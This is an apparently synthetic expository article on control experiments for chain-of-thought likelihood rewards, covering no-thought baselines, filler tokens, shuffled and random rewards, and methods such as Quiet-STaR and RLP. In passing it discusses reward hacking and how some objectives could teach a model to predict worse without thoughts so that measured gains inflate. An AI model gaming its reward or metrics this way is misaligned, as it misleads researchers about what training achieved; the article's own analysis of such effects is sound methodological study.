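# Control experiments for chain-of-thought gains in text prediction: reasoning, extra computation or prompt effect

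## What a likelihood gain measures and what can produce it

A language model often predicts a text better if it first writes out some reasoning about what is likely to follow. Several training methods have the model write such reasoning and give it a higher reward the more probability it then assigns to the real next stretch of text. But that probability can also rise from causes that have little to do with reasoning. Control experiments remove the reasoning, or replace it with a row of dots or with reasoning about a different document, and measure how much of the rise remains.

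### Scoring a text

A large language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its basic training is next-token prediction: developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a longer passage follows from the chain rule, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write as

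P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The product of hundreds of probabilities is extremely small, so people add the logarithms instead. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 contributes 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6. Longer passages get lower totals even when the predictions are equally good, so many papers divide by the number of tokens or report perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

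A model scores a real passage by taking the true text as input and assigning each word a probability given the true words before it. This is called teacher forcing. Even if the model's top prediction for the fifth word is wrong, it still computes the probability of the true sixth word from the true first five. The model generates no text during scoring, and a single pass over the passage gives all the probabilities.

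### From chain of thought to likelihood gain

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before it commits to an answer. Each token it writes joins its input, so later computation can build on it, though *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that later computation may also ignore it. In text prediction the model writes such a passage, the thought, after some context. The real text that follows the context is the continuation. A model called the scorer, which may or may not be the one that wrote the thought, supplies two log-probabilities, and the likelihood gain is their difference:

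likelihood gain = log p(continuation | context, thought) − log p(continuation | context)

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) includes the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" In a small example based on it, the context is "The climate of France's capital is", the thought is "The capital of France is Paris", and the continuation is "oceanic and mild". The probabilities in this example are invented.

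| Token | Without the thought | With the thought | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| oceanic | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 |
| and | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| mild | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| whole continuation | 0.005 | 0.05 | 2.30 |

The thought makes the continuation ten times as probable. This is a gain of log 10, or 2.30 nats (0.77 per token), and nearly all of it comes from one word. Perplexity falls 54 percent, from 5.8 to 2.7.

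A single word can also turn a gain into a loss. Had the thought lowered the probability of "mild" from 0.20 to 0.002, that token would have contributed −4.6 nats and the total would have been −2.5, even though the thought was right about the climate. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) reports this problem in a benchmark where one model forecasts the rest of an equation from a recent physics or mathematics paper, and a separate, fixed scorer measures how much the forecast raises the probability of the true ending. When a forecast matched the true equation for several tokens, the scorer gave a very high probability to the forecast's next token, so a harmless difference in notation led to a large penalty. The benchmark therefore counts no token as worse than −2 nats.

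### Rewards without an answer checker

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model for reaching a correct answer, so it needs a way to check the answer, such as an answer key in mathematics or unit tests in programming. A long proof or a novel comes with neither, but a likelihood reward requires only the text itself. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, add that the model doesn't need to produce an answer during training, since one pass over the reference answer gives the reward.

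The rewards in use fall into three main families. The first is the score with a thought minus the score without one, which *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) applies to ordinary web text. The second is the log-probability of a reference answer after the thought, with no baseline subtracted. *GeneralThinker* (2026), for example, replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and scores that. The third is the percentage by which a plan lowers the perplexity of a story's real next chapter, used in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025).

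Subtracting a no-thought score from the log-probability has a limited effect on training. The score is the same for every thought about a given context, so subtracting it doesn't change how those thoughts rank. If the training algorithm compares each thought only with the average of its group, the score cancels out. The subtraction mainly helps researchers interpret the result, because a raw log-probability of −3 could come from a useful thought or from an easy text.

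### Why an ideal predictor would gain nothing

It seems odd that a thought can help at all, because the model wrote it from context the scorer already has. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in the problem statement of *Quiet-STaR*, an early method for training such thoughts on web text. They write that in principle the thoughts provide "no advantage over an optimal language model".

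Call the context X, the thought T and the continuation Y. The writer of T has X, perhaps some random numbers for sampling, and nothing else that bears on Y. T and Y are therefore independent given X, so p(Y | X, T) = p(Y | X). An ideal predictor, one that has the true distribution of texts and can compute any probability from it, gets a gain of exactly zero from any such thought. The general result is called the data processing inequality. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states that no processing of outcomes, deterministic or probabilistic, can increase the mutual information between two random variables.

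So where the premise holds, a gain always reflects some limit of the scorer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information for a limited family V of predictors, such as every setting of the weights in a network of a given size. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average of −log p(Y) that any member of the family reaches with X as its input. The V-information from X to Y is the amount by which X lowers this average compared with no input. If the family contains every possible predictor, V-information is Shannon's ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. With a smaller family, the inequality can fail, and computation can create usable information.

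Their example is encryption. With unlimited computing time and the public key, anyone can work out a message from its encrypted form, or the encrypted form from the message, so the two carry the same Shannon information about anything one might want to predict. A reader with limited computing time gets a good deal from the plain text but almost nothing from the encrypted form. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make this dependence on the observer explicit in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They note that no observer with realistic computing time can distinguish the output of a strong pseudorandom generator from noise without the seed.

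A thought can make information in a text usable to the scorer, much as decryption does for a reader. The analogy is imperfect because V-information depends on the best predictor in a family, while a likelihood gain is measured on one fixed network. V-information can never be negative, since Xu and colleagues require every family to include the option of ignoring the input. A fixed scorer may lack that option, so a bad thought can make its predictions worse. Zelikman and colleagues had to blend the predictions made with and without the thought, because a pretrained model is not used to thoughts in the middle of a text and at first predicts less well with them. A fixed scorer will also usually fall short of the best its architecture could do on a given kind of text. A hint that only identifies the kind of text may recover part of that shortfall, raising the likelihood without any inference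 about the continuation.

Even an ideal scorer would gain from a forecast that carries information the scorer lacks. This can happen in Ranard's benchmark, where the forecasting model gets 10,000 characters of the paper's preceding text, while the scorer gets only the opening of the equation and the forecast. Ranard therefore compares each forecast with a control in which the scorer gets raw text from just before the equation, with the same character budget.

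### Five causes of a gain

The training methods are meant to improve predictions through reasoning in the content of the chain of thought. In the French example, Prystawski and colleagues point out that encyclopedia pages on countries name the capital and pages on cities describe the climate, but pages on countries seldom describe the climate of the capital. A model trained on such pages can estimate each half of the question well but the whole poorly, and writing "Paris" lets it join the halves. For a simple chain of variables, they proved that a model trained only on neighbouring pairs guesses uniformly about distant ones, and that stepping through the variables in between brings the estimate closer to the truth. They then trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on samples from artificial networks of 100 variables. Intermediate steps improved the probability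 estimates only when the training samples had this local structure.

Reasoning can also get around a limit on depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats one pass through a transformer as a circuit with few layers. To raise accuracy above what such a circuit can reach, a thought must consist of tokens that build on one another, over a number of steps that grows with the size of the input. Humans need not be able to read these tokens. Control experiments can test whether a gain comes from such steps by truncating or shuffling the thought, which should destroy much of the gain if it does.

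A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so placing any tokens before the continuation, even meaningless ones, gives it more computation to use. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that solved complex reasoning tasks while writing only dots. It is disputed how much of the benefit of ordinary chains of thought comes from this extra computation. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) contrasts the view that the benefit comes from the facts and intermediate values in the text with the view that the tokens mainly provide computation before the model must commit to an answer. Filler tokens control for this cause by giving the scorer as many token positions as the thought did, but without the thought's content.

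A prompt effect is a gain from a cue about task, style or format that would serve many contexts equally well. Ranard has a toy case in which the true ending of an equation is a sum of three symbols. Placing the sentence "Here are some equations involving some sums" before the equation gave a better score than his standard template with no forecast in it, even though the sentence predicts nothing about this particular sum. The empty template may be a poor baseline, since it first shows the scorer an equation that breaks off, so some of the gain may come from avoiding that harm. Jurafsky and Martin note a similar effect with worked examples, which can improve a model's results even when their answers are wrong, because they mostly show the task and the output format. Generic help also occurs in likelihood training, and *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a penalty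 against story plans whose advice would fit any chapter. Moving thoughts between contexts can reveal a prompt effect, because a thought that helps just as much in a context it wasn't written for was working as a prompt.

Weight changes come in once someone trains the model. A model that has trained on physics papers will give the next physics paper a higher probability, with or without a thought, because it has picked up the notation. Rewards based on the log-probability of a reference answer can bring this about directly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which training moves the weights, as the average of

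log π(a\* | p, z) ∇ log π(z | p) + ∇ log π(a\* | p, z)

where p is the prompt, z the thought, a\* the reference answer and π the model. The left-hand term makes helpful thoughts more frequent. The right-hand term is ordinary training on the reference answer, and it would raise the answer's probability even if the thoughts never improved. Hatamizadeh and colleagues leave it out and update the model only through the tokens of the thought, but the same weights write the thought and predict the text, so a shift in prediction remains possible. The control is a no-thought baseline computed with the trained weights, together with a model trained on the same text without thoughts.

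Finally, a gain can come from leakage, in which the target text, or knowledge of it, reaches the thought by a route other than inference from the context. For example, the writer may have seen the paper during its own training and recite the equation from memory. The premise of the ideal-predictor argument then fails, and any scorer would gain. Leakage cannot be identified from the size of the gain. When Ranard put the exact ending of his toy equation into the forecast, the score was about −0.01 nats per token, almost the maximum of zero, and it would have been the same whether a model had derived, remembered or copied the ending. The control is to score the thought on held-out continuations, meaning text that was not used in training or in choosing or writing the thought.

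## No-thought baselines and the effect of training itself

Training on thoughts also changes the weights that score the text, so the size of the reported likelihood gain depends on which no-thought baseline researchers subtract.

### One thought, five baselines

Suppose a trained model reads an instruction to think, a context and its own thought, then gives the continuation an average log-probability of −1.70 nats per token. The table compares this score with five baselines. All the numbers are invented.

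| Baseline, always without the thought | Score | Likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | −2.00 | 0.30 |
| Lagged copy of the trained weights | −1.95 | 0.25 |
| Current trained weights | −1.80 | 0.10 |
| Separate model trained on the same text without thoughts | −1.77 | 0.07 |
| Current trained weights, with the instruction | −1.75 | 0.05 |

If the no-thought baseline uses the untrained weights, everything the model learned in training counts as a gain from the thought. A lagged copy, which is a running average of the model's earlier weights, has the same problem to a lesser degree. The gain measured against it includes both the gain over the current weights (0.10) and what the model has learned since (0.15).

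The comparison in the last row changes only the thought, but it is a fair baseline only if the trained model still predicts normally without one. A method that only scores text after a thought doesn't train the model to do this. If the no-thought score in the last row fell from −1.75 to −2.05, the gain would rise from 0.05 to 0.35 with no improvement in what the model predicts after thinking. Some objectives would even encourage this. If training followed the gradient of the whole difference, log p(continuation | context, thought) − log p(continuation | context), it would raise the first term and lower the second, teaching the model to predict badly without thoughts. Researchers can catch this by reporting the no-thought score before and after training alongside the gain.

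A no-thought baseline computed with the current weights can also be wrong in the other direction, because the same network makes both predictions. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2026) studied Qwen3, a family of models with a thinking mode and a no-thinking mode that differ only in a few tokens of the prompt. They applied reinforcement learning in the no-thinking mode, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics rose from 17 to 43 percent. They then reset a small component of the network's activations that distinguishes the two modes to the original model's values. This removed three quarters of the gain, while resetting a control component of the same size removed 22 percent. Much of the apparent improvement in answering without thoughts was reasoning behaviour from the thinking mode. (The "thinking leakage" of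 the title is unrelated to leakage of the target text.) Likelihood methods train the model with thoughts, so the spillover would have to run the other way, from thinking to no-thinking. If it does, it raises the no-thought score and hides part of the training's effect.

The tokens that mark an empty thought can themselves change a model's predictions. In Qwen3's no-thinking mode, the prompt ends with an empty thought block of four tokens. When Zhu and colleagues deleted this block, the distance between the original model's next-token predictions and those of its thinking mode shrank by 88 to 93 percent. The measured gain can therefore be quite different depending on whether the baseline includes an empty block.

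A separate model trained on the same text without thoughts helps answer the more practical question of whether thoughts help more than ordinary training. It is a fair control only if it was trained with a sensible learning rate and enough updates, because an undertrained model makes the thoughts look useful even if they aren't.

A thinking model may outperform its no-thought baseline partly because of its instructions, which are easy to overlook. In RLP, the web-text method from 2025, a system prompt tells the thinking model to think briefly and then continue the text in the same style, notation and tone. Hatamizadeh and colleagues define the baseline as a prediction from the context alone and don't specify whether it receives this prompt. The one thought they print in full, about a news item on a school ornament competition, predicts "a specific detail" such as what the winners receive,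 and then adds "Maintain the neutral news tone", which only repeats the instruction. If the baseline lacks the instruction, such a thought can raise the probability of the next word just by restating it.

Prompts alone can have large effects. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the team that ran the random-reward experiments described below, reports that a "spurious prompt" improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 percent over the default prompt on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is meant to improve reasoning, it should at least beat what prompting achieves without training. It makes sense to hold thoughts to the same standard and check that they improve prediction more than a change of prompt does.

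### Quiet-STaR and its mixing head

Zelikman and colleagues faced most of these choices in 2024. In Quiet-STaR the model, Mistral 7B, writes several short thoughts after every token of a web page, each between learned start and end markers. A small additional network, the mixing head, reads the model's internal state with and without the thought and outputs a weight w. The final prediction blends the two sets of logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

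blended logits = w × logits with the thought + (1 − w) × logits without it

The reward for a thought is the log-probability of the next few true tokens under this blend, minus the log of the average over all thoughts at the same position. It compares thoughts with one another, and the prediction made without a thought enters only through the blend. Zelikman and colleagues also tried using the difference between the scores with and without a thought as the reward. This was a strong baseline, but comparing several thoughts did better by about 0.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 3 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

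The mixing head makes the gain harder to interpret. It can give a bad thought little or no weight, so an average gain near zero doesn't mean that the thoughts were harmless. Blending may also help even if the thought contains nothing useful, because the average of two imperfect predictions is often better than either one.

Training included an ordinary next-token loss, so the model learned from the web text, a collection of mathematical pages, while it learned to think. Without fine-tuning on either test, accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA. These gains are measured against Mistral before this training, so they include any effect of the text itself. The paper also plots the accuracy of a second model trained on the same pages without thoughts. Training on C4, a more general web corpus, produced smaller gains, to 8.1 percent on GSM8K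 and 42.6 percent on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy also increased with the length of the thoughts, which either reasoning or extra computation could explain.

For the text itself, the average improvement in prediction was close to zero. The improvement was concentrated on hard tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Zelikman and colleagues had expected this because most words in most texts need no thought. The pattern fits their account, but it can also be an artifact of how the tokens are sorted. If a researcher classifies tokens as hard when the no-thought model gave them a low probability, some of those low probabilities will be chance errors specific to that model. Almost any other model of similar quality would do better on those tokens and worse on the ones where the first model's probability was high by chance. Sorting the tokens by a third model's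 scores removes this effect.

Quiet-STaR also argues that the content of the thoughts matters by comparing its results with earlier work on pause tokens, where a single learned token takes the place of a thought. That work reported a rise from 26.9 to 28.8 percent on CommonsenseQA and a decline on GSM8K. However, its researchers fine-tuned on the tests' own training data and used a model that started almost ten points lower, so the figures don't show how meaningless tokens would have affected Mistral in the Quiet-STaR setup.

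### RLP and equal training compute

RLP compares each thought with a no-thought score instead of with other thoughts. One network writes a thought of up to 2,048 tokens and then predicts a single token, chosen at random from the document. A lagged copy of the network supplies the no-thought score. After each update, the copy's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the current weights.

The copy changes slowly compared with the length of the runs. Many of the published experiments lasted 200 updates, after which the starting weights still made up about 82 percent of the copy (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Even late in training, the reward is therefore close to a comparison with the untrained model, the first row of the table above.

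A perplexity test in the appendix has a related problem. After RLP training, perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 5.83 to 4.48, which is a drop in loss of about 0.27 nats per token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the thoughts help predict ordinary text, but they give only one number per model and don't state whether the trained model wrote thoughts during the test. Separating the effect of the thoughts from the effect of the changed weights would require testing both models with and without thoughts.

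Their main evidence is accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks. The following runs all start from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and use the same reasoning dataset.

| Training | Text used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.19 |
| Next-token prediction, equal tokens | 170 million tokens | 35.01 |
| Next-token prediction, equal training FLOPs | 6 billion tokens | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.36 |

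FLOPs are arithmetic operations. RLP needs many more of them per document, because it writes 16 thoughts for each one, so equal tokens would be an unfair comparison. The equal-token baseline was weak for another reason too. With batches of 6 million tokens, it made only about 28 updates, against 200 for RLP. The equal-FLOP baseline read 35 times as much text, made about 1,000 updates and still finished 5.3 points behind. (One passage in the appendix gives its score as 35.60, but in the main results that figure belongs to a model trained on a billion tokens of a different mixture.)

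The match in FLOPs is approximate. Hatamizadeh and colleagues count each generated token as if the model had trained on it, and argue that this favours the baseline because generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. But RLP trains on its thought tokens as well as generating them. An error in this count is unlikely to explain 5.3 points, since training on 35 times more text raised the baseline's score by only three points.

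So reading more of the same text, with about the same training compute, doesn't produce the RLP result. But on these benchmarks a model can write out a solution before it answers, and the comparison doesn't fix how many tokens each model writes. If RLP makes a model write longer solutions, the model uses more computation per question at inference, and matching training FLOPs doesn't correct for that.

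Results after further training suggest that part of the gain comes from practice at answering questions. In a longer run on a general text mixture, the RLP model led the ordinarily trained one by 5.2 points, but by only 2.6 after both went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In a 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, the lead over the base model shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after post-training. Ordinary post-training apparently supplies most, but not all, of what RLP had added to that model.

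Hatamizadeh and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the model's output during training. The untrained model scored 34.03 on the average they used in this experiment.

| Maximum output length (tokens) | Average score |
|---|---|
| 64 | 11.50 |
| 128 | 9.96 |
| 256 | 14.08 |
| 512 | 24.65 |
| 1,024 | 38.89 |
| 2,048 | 42.17 |
| 4,096 | 42.21 |

They conclude that performance depends mainly on the capacity for thought. But training with every limit up to 512 tokens left the model worse than no training, and at 64 tokens its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54 to 3 percent. Much of the steep rise therefore only reverses the harm from training with short limits, which perhaps cut thoughts off or taught the model to answer too briefly. Above 512 tokens, a higher limit allows both more reasoning and more computation, so varying the limit can't separate their effects.

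### Why a shared baseline drops out of training

When a training algorithm compares each thought only with the average of its group, the no-thought score cancels. Let sᵢ be the log-probability of the continuation after thought i, s̄ the group's average, and b the no-thought score. Each reward is sᵢ − b and the average reward is s̄ − b, so thought i's advantage over the group is

(sᵢ − b) − (s̄ − b) = sᵢ − s̄

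The baseline cancels out, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as some algorithms do, doesn't restore it, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the standard deviation.

An example from the RLP appendix has four thoughts with rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. All four made the prediction worse than the baseline, but training makes the last one more frequent because its reward is 0.25 above the average. If the baseline had been one nat lower, the rewards would have been 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, and the last would still have been 0.25 above the average. The model would have received the same update, even though the training log would have shown all four thoughts improving on the baseline.

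With one thought per context there is no group average to cancel against, but b still has no effect on average. Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove this for any quantity that doesn't depend on the thought. The baseline adds b∇log π(z) to the update, where π(z) is the probability of writing thought z, and averaging over thoughts gives

b Σ π(z) ∇log π(z) = b Σ ∇π(z) = b ∇1 = 0

since the probabilities always sum to 1. A baseline can reduce the noise in the update, but it can't change the average direction.

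This conflicts with Hatamizadeh and colleagues' claim that their lagged copy discourages reward hacking. They write that too little lag makes the reward collapse, while too much makes gains artificially easy. To support their choice of lag, they trained four models, moving the copy by 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05 percent per update, and got average scores of 38.82, 39.21, 39.54 and 39.20. They describe this as a bell-shaped curve with a clear peak. In their published algorithm, however, the copy affects only b, so the lag should not affect the trained model. Unless their code departs from the algorithm, the 0.7-point spread is a rough measure of chance variation between runs and can help in judging their other results.

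The same cancellation happens when researchers add a control score to the reward and that score is the same for every thought in the group. For example, subtracting the score that a row of dots gets in the same context would not discourage thoughts that only supply computation, because the model would learn exactly what it would have learned without the subtraction. To influence training, the control score has to differ from thought to thought. It could be the score that the same thought gets in another context, or the score of a shuffled version of the thought.

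The baseline can affect training when it is used in some way other than subtraction. If the reward is a percentage reduction in perplexity, as in the work on story chapters, each context's baseline sets the scale of its rewards and so affects how strongly that context counts. Discarding contexts in which no thought beats the baseline would change which examples the model learns from, but still not the order of the thoughts within each group.

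### When the thoughts disappear

A log-probability reward makes helpful thoughts more frequent, but part of its gradient is ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answer. The natural control is therefore a model fine-tuned on the same answers without thoughts.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran this control on two models of about 3 billion parameters. For long answers they used NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long responses. The scores are log-probabilities per token on validation examples, averaged over answers. The thought lengths include about five formatting tokens.

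| Data and model | Thought length before → after | Untrained model | Log-probability reward | Fine-tuned without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaProof, Llama | 474 → 9 | −1.29 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| NuminaProof, Qwen | 226 → 5 | −1.18 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca, Llama | 134 → 14 | −1.35 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Alpaca, Qwen | 84 → 17 | −1.40 | −0.89 | −0.89 |

The method gains between 0.17 and 0.51 nats per token over the untrained models but nothing over fine-tuning without thoughts, and the thoughts have almost disappeared. Anyone who saw only the untrained baseline could have attributed the gain to reasoning.

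On short mathematical answers, models score higher with thoughts than under the same control. On the MATH benchmark, the Llama model's average log-probability for the answer was −0.79 with thoughts of about 300 tokens, compared with −0.97 for fine-tuning without them, and Qwen's was −0.44 compared with −0.69. These figures understate the benefit because they average the log-probability over single thoughts. If one thought gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and another, equally likely, gives it 0.005, the model's actual chance of producing the answer is about 0.25, or −1.4 nats, but the average of the two log-probabilities is −3.0. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the probabilities over 32 thoughts before taking the logarithm, the scores improved to −0.68 for Llama and −0.39 for Qwen.

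The thoughts may start to collapse on long answers because, before training, longer thoughts tend to be followed by lower log-probabilities for the answer to the same problem. The authors had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 thoughts for each of 100 problems and found this negative correlation within individual NuminaProof problems, although the correlation was slightly positive when all problems were pooled. Training compares thoughts only with others for the same problem, so it follows the negative correlation and shortens them. The correlation was also negative on MATH, but there the thoughts got shorter at first and then recovered.

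They have no complete explanation for the missing recovery. Long thoughts may simply take longer to learn, because it is harder to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. A penalty on short thoughts should then have improved the predictions, but it preserved the thoughts' length and made the predictions worse. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect. A long answer may also give the network enough room to reason internally while processing it, so that a written thought adds little.

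Thoughts may also have shortened during training because untrained models are bad at predicting an answer that follows a thought. To test this, a model was first fine-tuned on answers with its own thoughts in context, without training the thoughts. When training started from that model, thoughts settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of collapsing, so unfamiliarity explains part of the shortening. But the predictions still only matched fine-tuning without thoughts. According to the paper, earlier work with a related reward eventually overtook fine-tuning on long answers, after training about ten times as long with larger batches. The null result may therefore depend on the training budget.

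### Random rewards as a control for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also change a model in ways that don't depend on which thoughts were rewarded. For example, it might strengthen a habit the model already had. A direct test is to assign rewards at random while keeping the prompts, sampling and number of updates the same.

In theory, training on random rewards should achieve nothing on average. A random reward doesn't depend on the response, so its expected contribution is zero, for the same reason that the baseline's is. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Without the random-reward control, readers would naturally have attributed the whole 29.1 points to learning from correct answers.

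The result depends heavily on the model and the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on the AIME 2025 competition. It lists three competing explanations and describes the question as open.

One explanation is clipping, the limit that the training algorithm, GRPO, places on how far a single update can change the probability of a token. The zero-average argument above assumes no clipping. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this limit acts unevenly and amplifies behaviour that was already common, even when the rewards carry no information. For Qwen, that behaviour is writing out code while solving a problem. The Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*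 reports that the frequency of this behaviour rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent under spurious rewards, and that accuracy rose with it.

A second explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) offers a third explanation, which doesn't require the model to have seen the test problems. More accurate models produce fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer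 mistakes.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that none of these is enough alone. They used synthetic problems, which rules out memorised answers as the full explanation. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B, taken from slightly different points in its original training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later version generated the responses, its own accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points and the earlier version's by 2.9. When the earlier version generated them, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. Because both versions were trained on the same rewarded mistakes, the difference between their gains must come from the models themselves.

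They also trained on random tokens in place of the problems. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Training had apparently built into the weights a way of responding that the instruction triggers, even though there was no problem to reason about. This resembles a prompt effect that has become permanent. The largest gains call for some caution, because the best runs were chosen by their accuracy on held-out problems, which uses information about correctness that random rewards don't provide. In one condition the best run gained 66.5 points, while the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points.

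For likelihood rewards, a good version of this control shuffles the rewards among the thoughts written for the same context. This keeps the same set of rewards but breaks the link between each thought and its usefulness. Zhu and colleagues did this for a single training step. The real rewards moved the network's activations towards the thinking mode, while the shuffled rewards moved them slightly away. With a log-probability reward, the shuffling should affect only the part of the gradient that changes which thoughts the model writes, so that the models trained with real and shuffled rewards get the same fine-tuning on the answers.

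Neither Hatamizadeh and colleagues nor Kwiatkowski and colleagues report a run with random or shuffled rewards. The closest RLP experiment is a comparison with Reinforcement Pre-Training, an earlier method that also trains a model to write thoughts before predicting a token, but rewards it only for predicting the token correctly. RLP scored 1.7 points higher when both methods read the same amount of text, and 7.2 points higher when they also received rewards on the same number of tokens. The type of reward therefore seems to matter, but both rewards carried information, so the experiment can't show how much either method would have gained from an uninformative one. A random-reward run would also have to start from the same checkpoint as the method it controls for, since the two OLMo versions were only 5 billion training tokens apart and responded very differently.

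## Filler tokens and the effect of extra computation

A thought gives the scorer words to draw on and perhaps several hundred extra token positions in which to compute. A no-thought baseline removes both, while replacing the thought with filler tokens removes the words but keeps the extra positions.

### Procedure

The filler control replaces a 200-token thought between the context and the real continuation with 200 dots, keeping the instruction and the markers around the thought. A model with the same weights scores the same continuation in both versions. The gain over filler is the continuation's log-probability after the thought minus its log-probability after the dots. The scorer has the same number of positions in both versions, and the continuation is equally far from the context.

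The filler has to match the thought's length in tokens, because many tokenizers merge a run of dots into a few tokens and split some numbers into several. It also needs the marker that closes the thought. After 200 dots the most likely next token is another dot, so without the marker the first word of the continuation could get a very low probability for that reason alone. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) reports this problem on mathematics questions. Models did much better with the filler before the final "Answer:" cue than after it. The paper suggests that models tend to predict more filler when it comes after the cue.

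### More width but no more depth

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token position and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention lets a position use the hidden states of earlier positions. To predict the token after a context of K tokens, the model can therefore use K hidden states per layer. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *Think before you speak* that adding M uninformative tokens raises this number to K + M. The extra positions come after the context, so each can combine information from all of it. The model might retrieve a fact at one extra position and add two numbers at another, then use both results at the position that predicts the next word.

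However many dots there are, the model's depth still limits how many dependent steps it can compute. A result computed at one dot in layer 10 can reach the next dot only in layer 11 or higher, so a 60-layer model can compute a chain of at most about 60 steps. When a model writes out a thought, it turns its top-layer state into a token and feeds that token back in at the bottom. Each token can start a new pass through all 60 layers, so a 200-token thought allows up to 200 consecutive passes.

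In complexity theory, TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length, and gates that can take majority votes. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer without written reasoning can only solve problems in TC⁰. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens doesn't change this, because the circuit gets wider but not deeper, and its size is still polynomial in the input's length. A long enough chain of thought does take a transformer beyond TC⁰. For example, theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes the problem of following a ball through a long series of swaps among five cups, where each step depends on the one before.

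The theorem concerns inputs of growing length, so filler could still help a particular model answer a particular question, even a question that people solve step by step. The model may have enough layers to carry out a short chain of steps, and it can sometimes replace a deep computation with a wide one that checks many possibilities at once.

When the task is to score a text, the scorer receives the finished thought as input and processes all of it in one pass, exactly as it processes dots. The serial computation happened earlier, while the writer was producing the thought, and its results reach the scorer only through the words. Filler therefore matches the scorer's computation but not the writer's.

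### Tests from 2022 to 2024

For some years, experiments with filler tokens suggested that extra computation did not explain the gains from chain-of-thought prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and included a "variable compute only" condition, in which the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. It did about as well as with no intermediate text. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced written reasoning with dots and found no benefit. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

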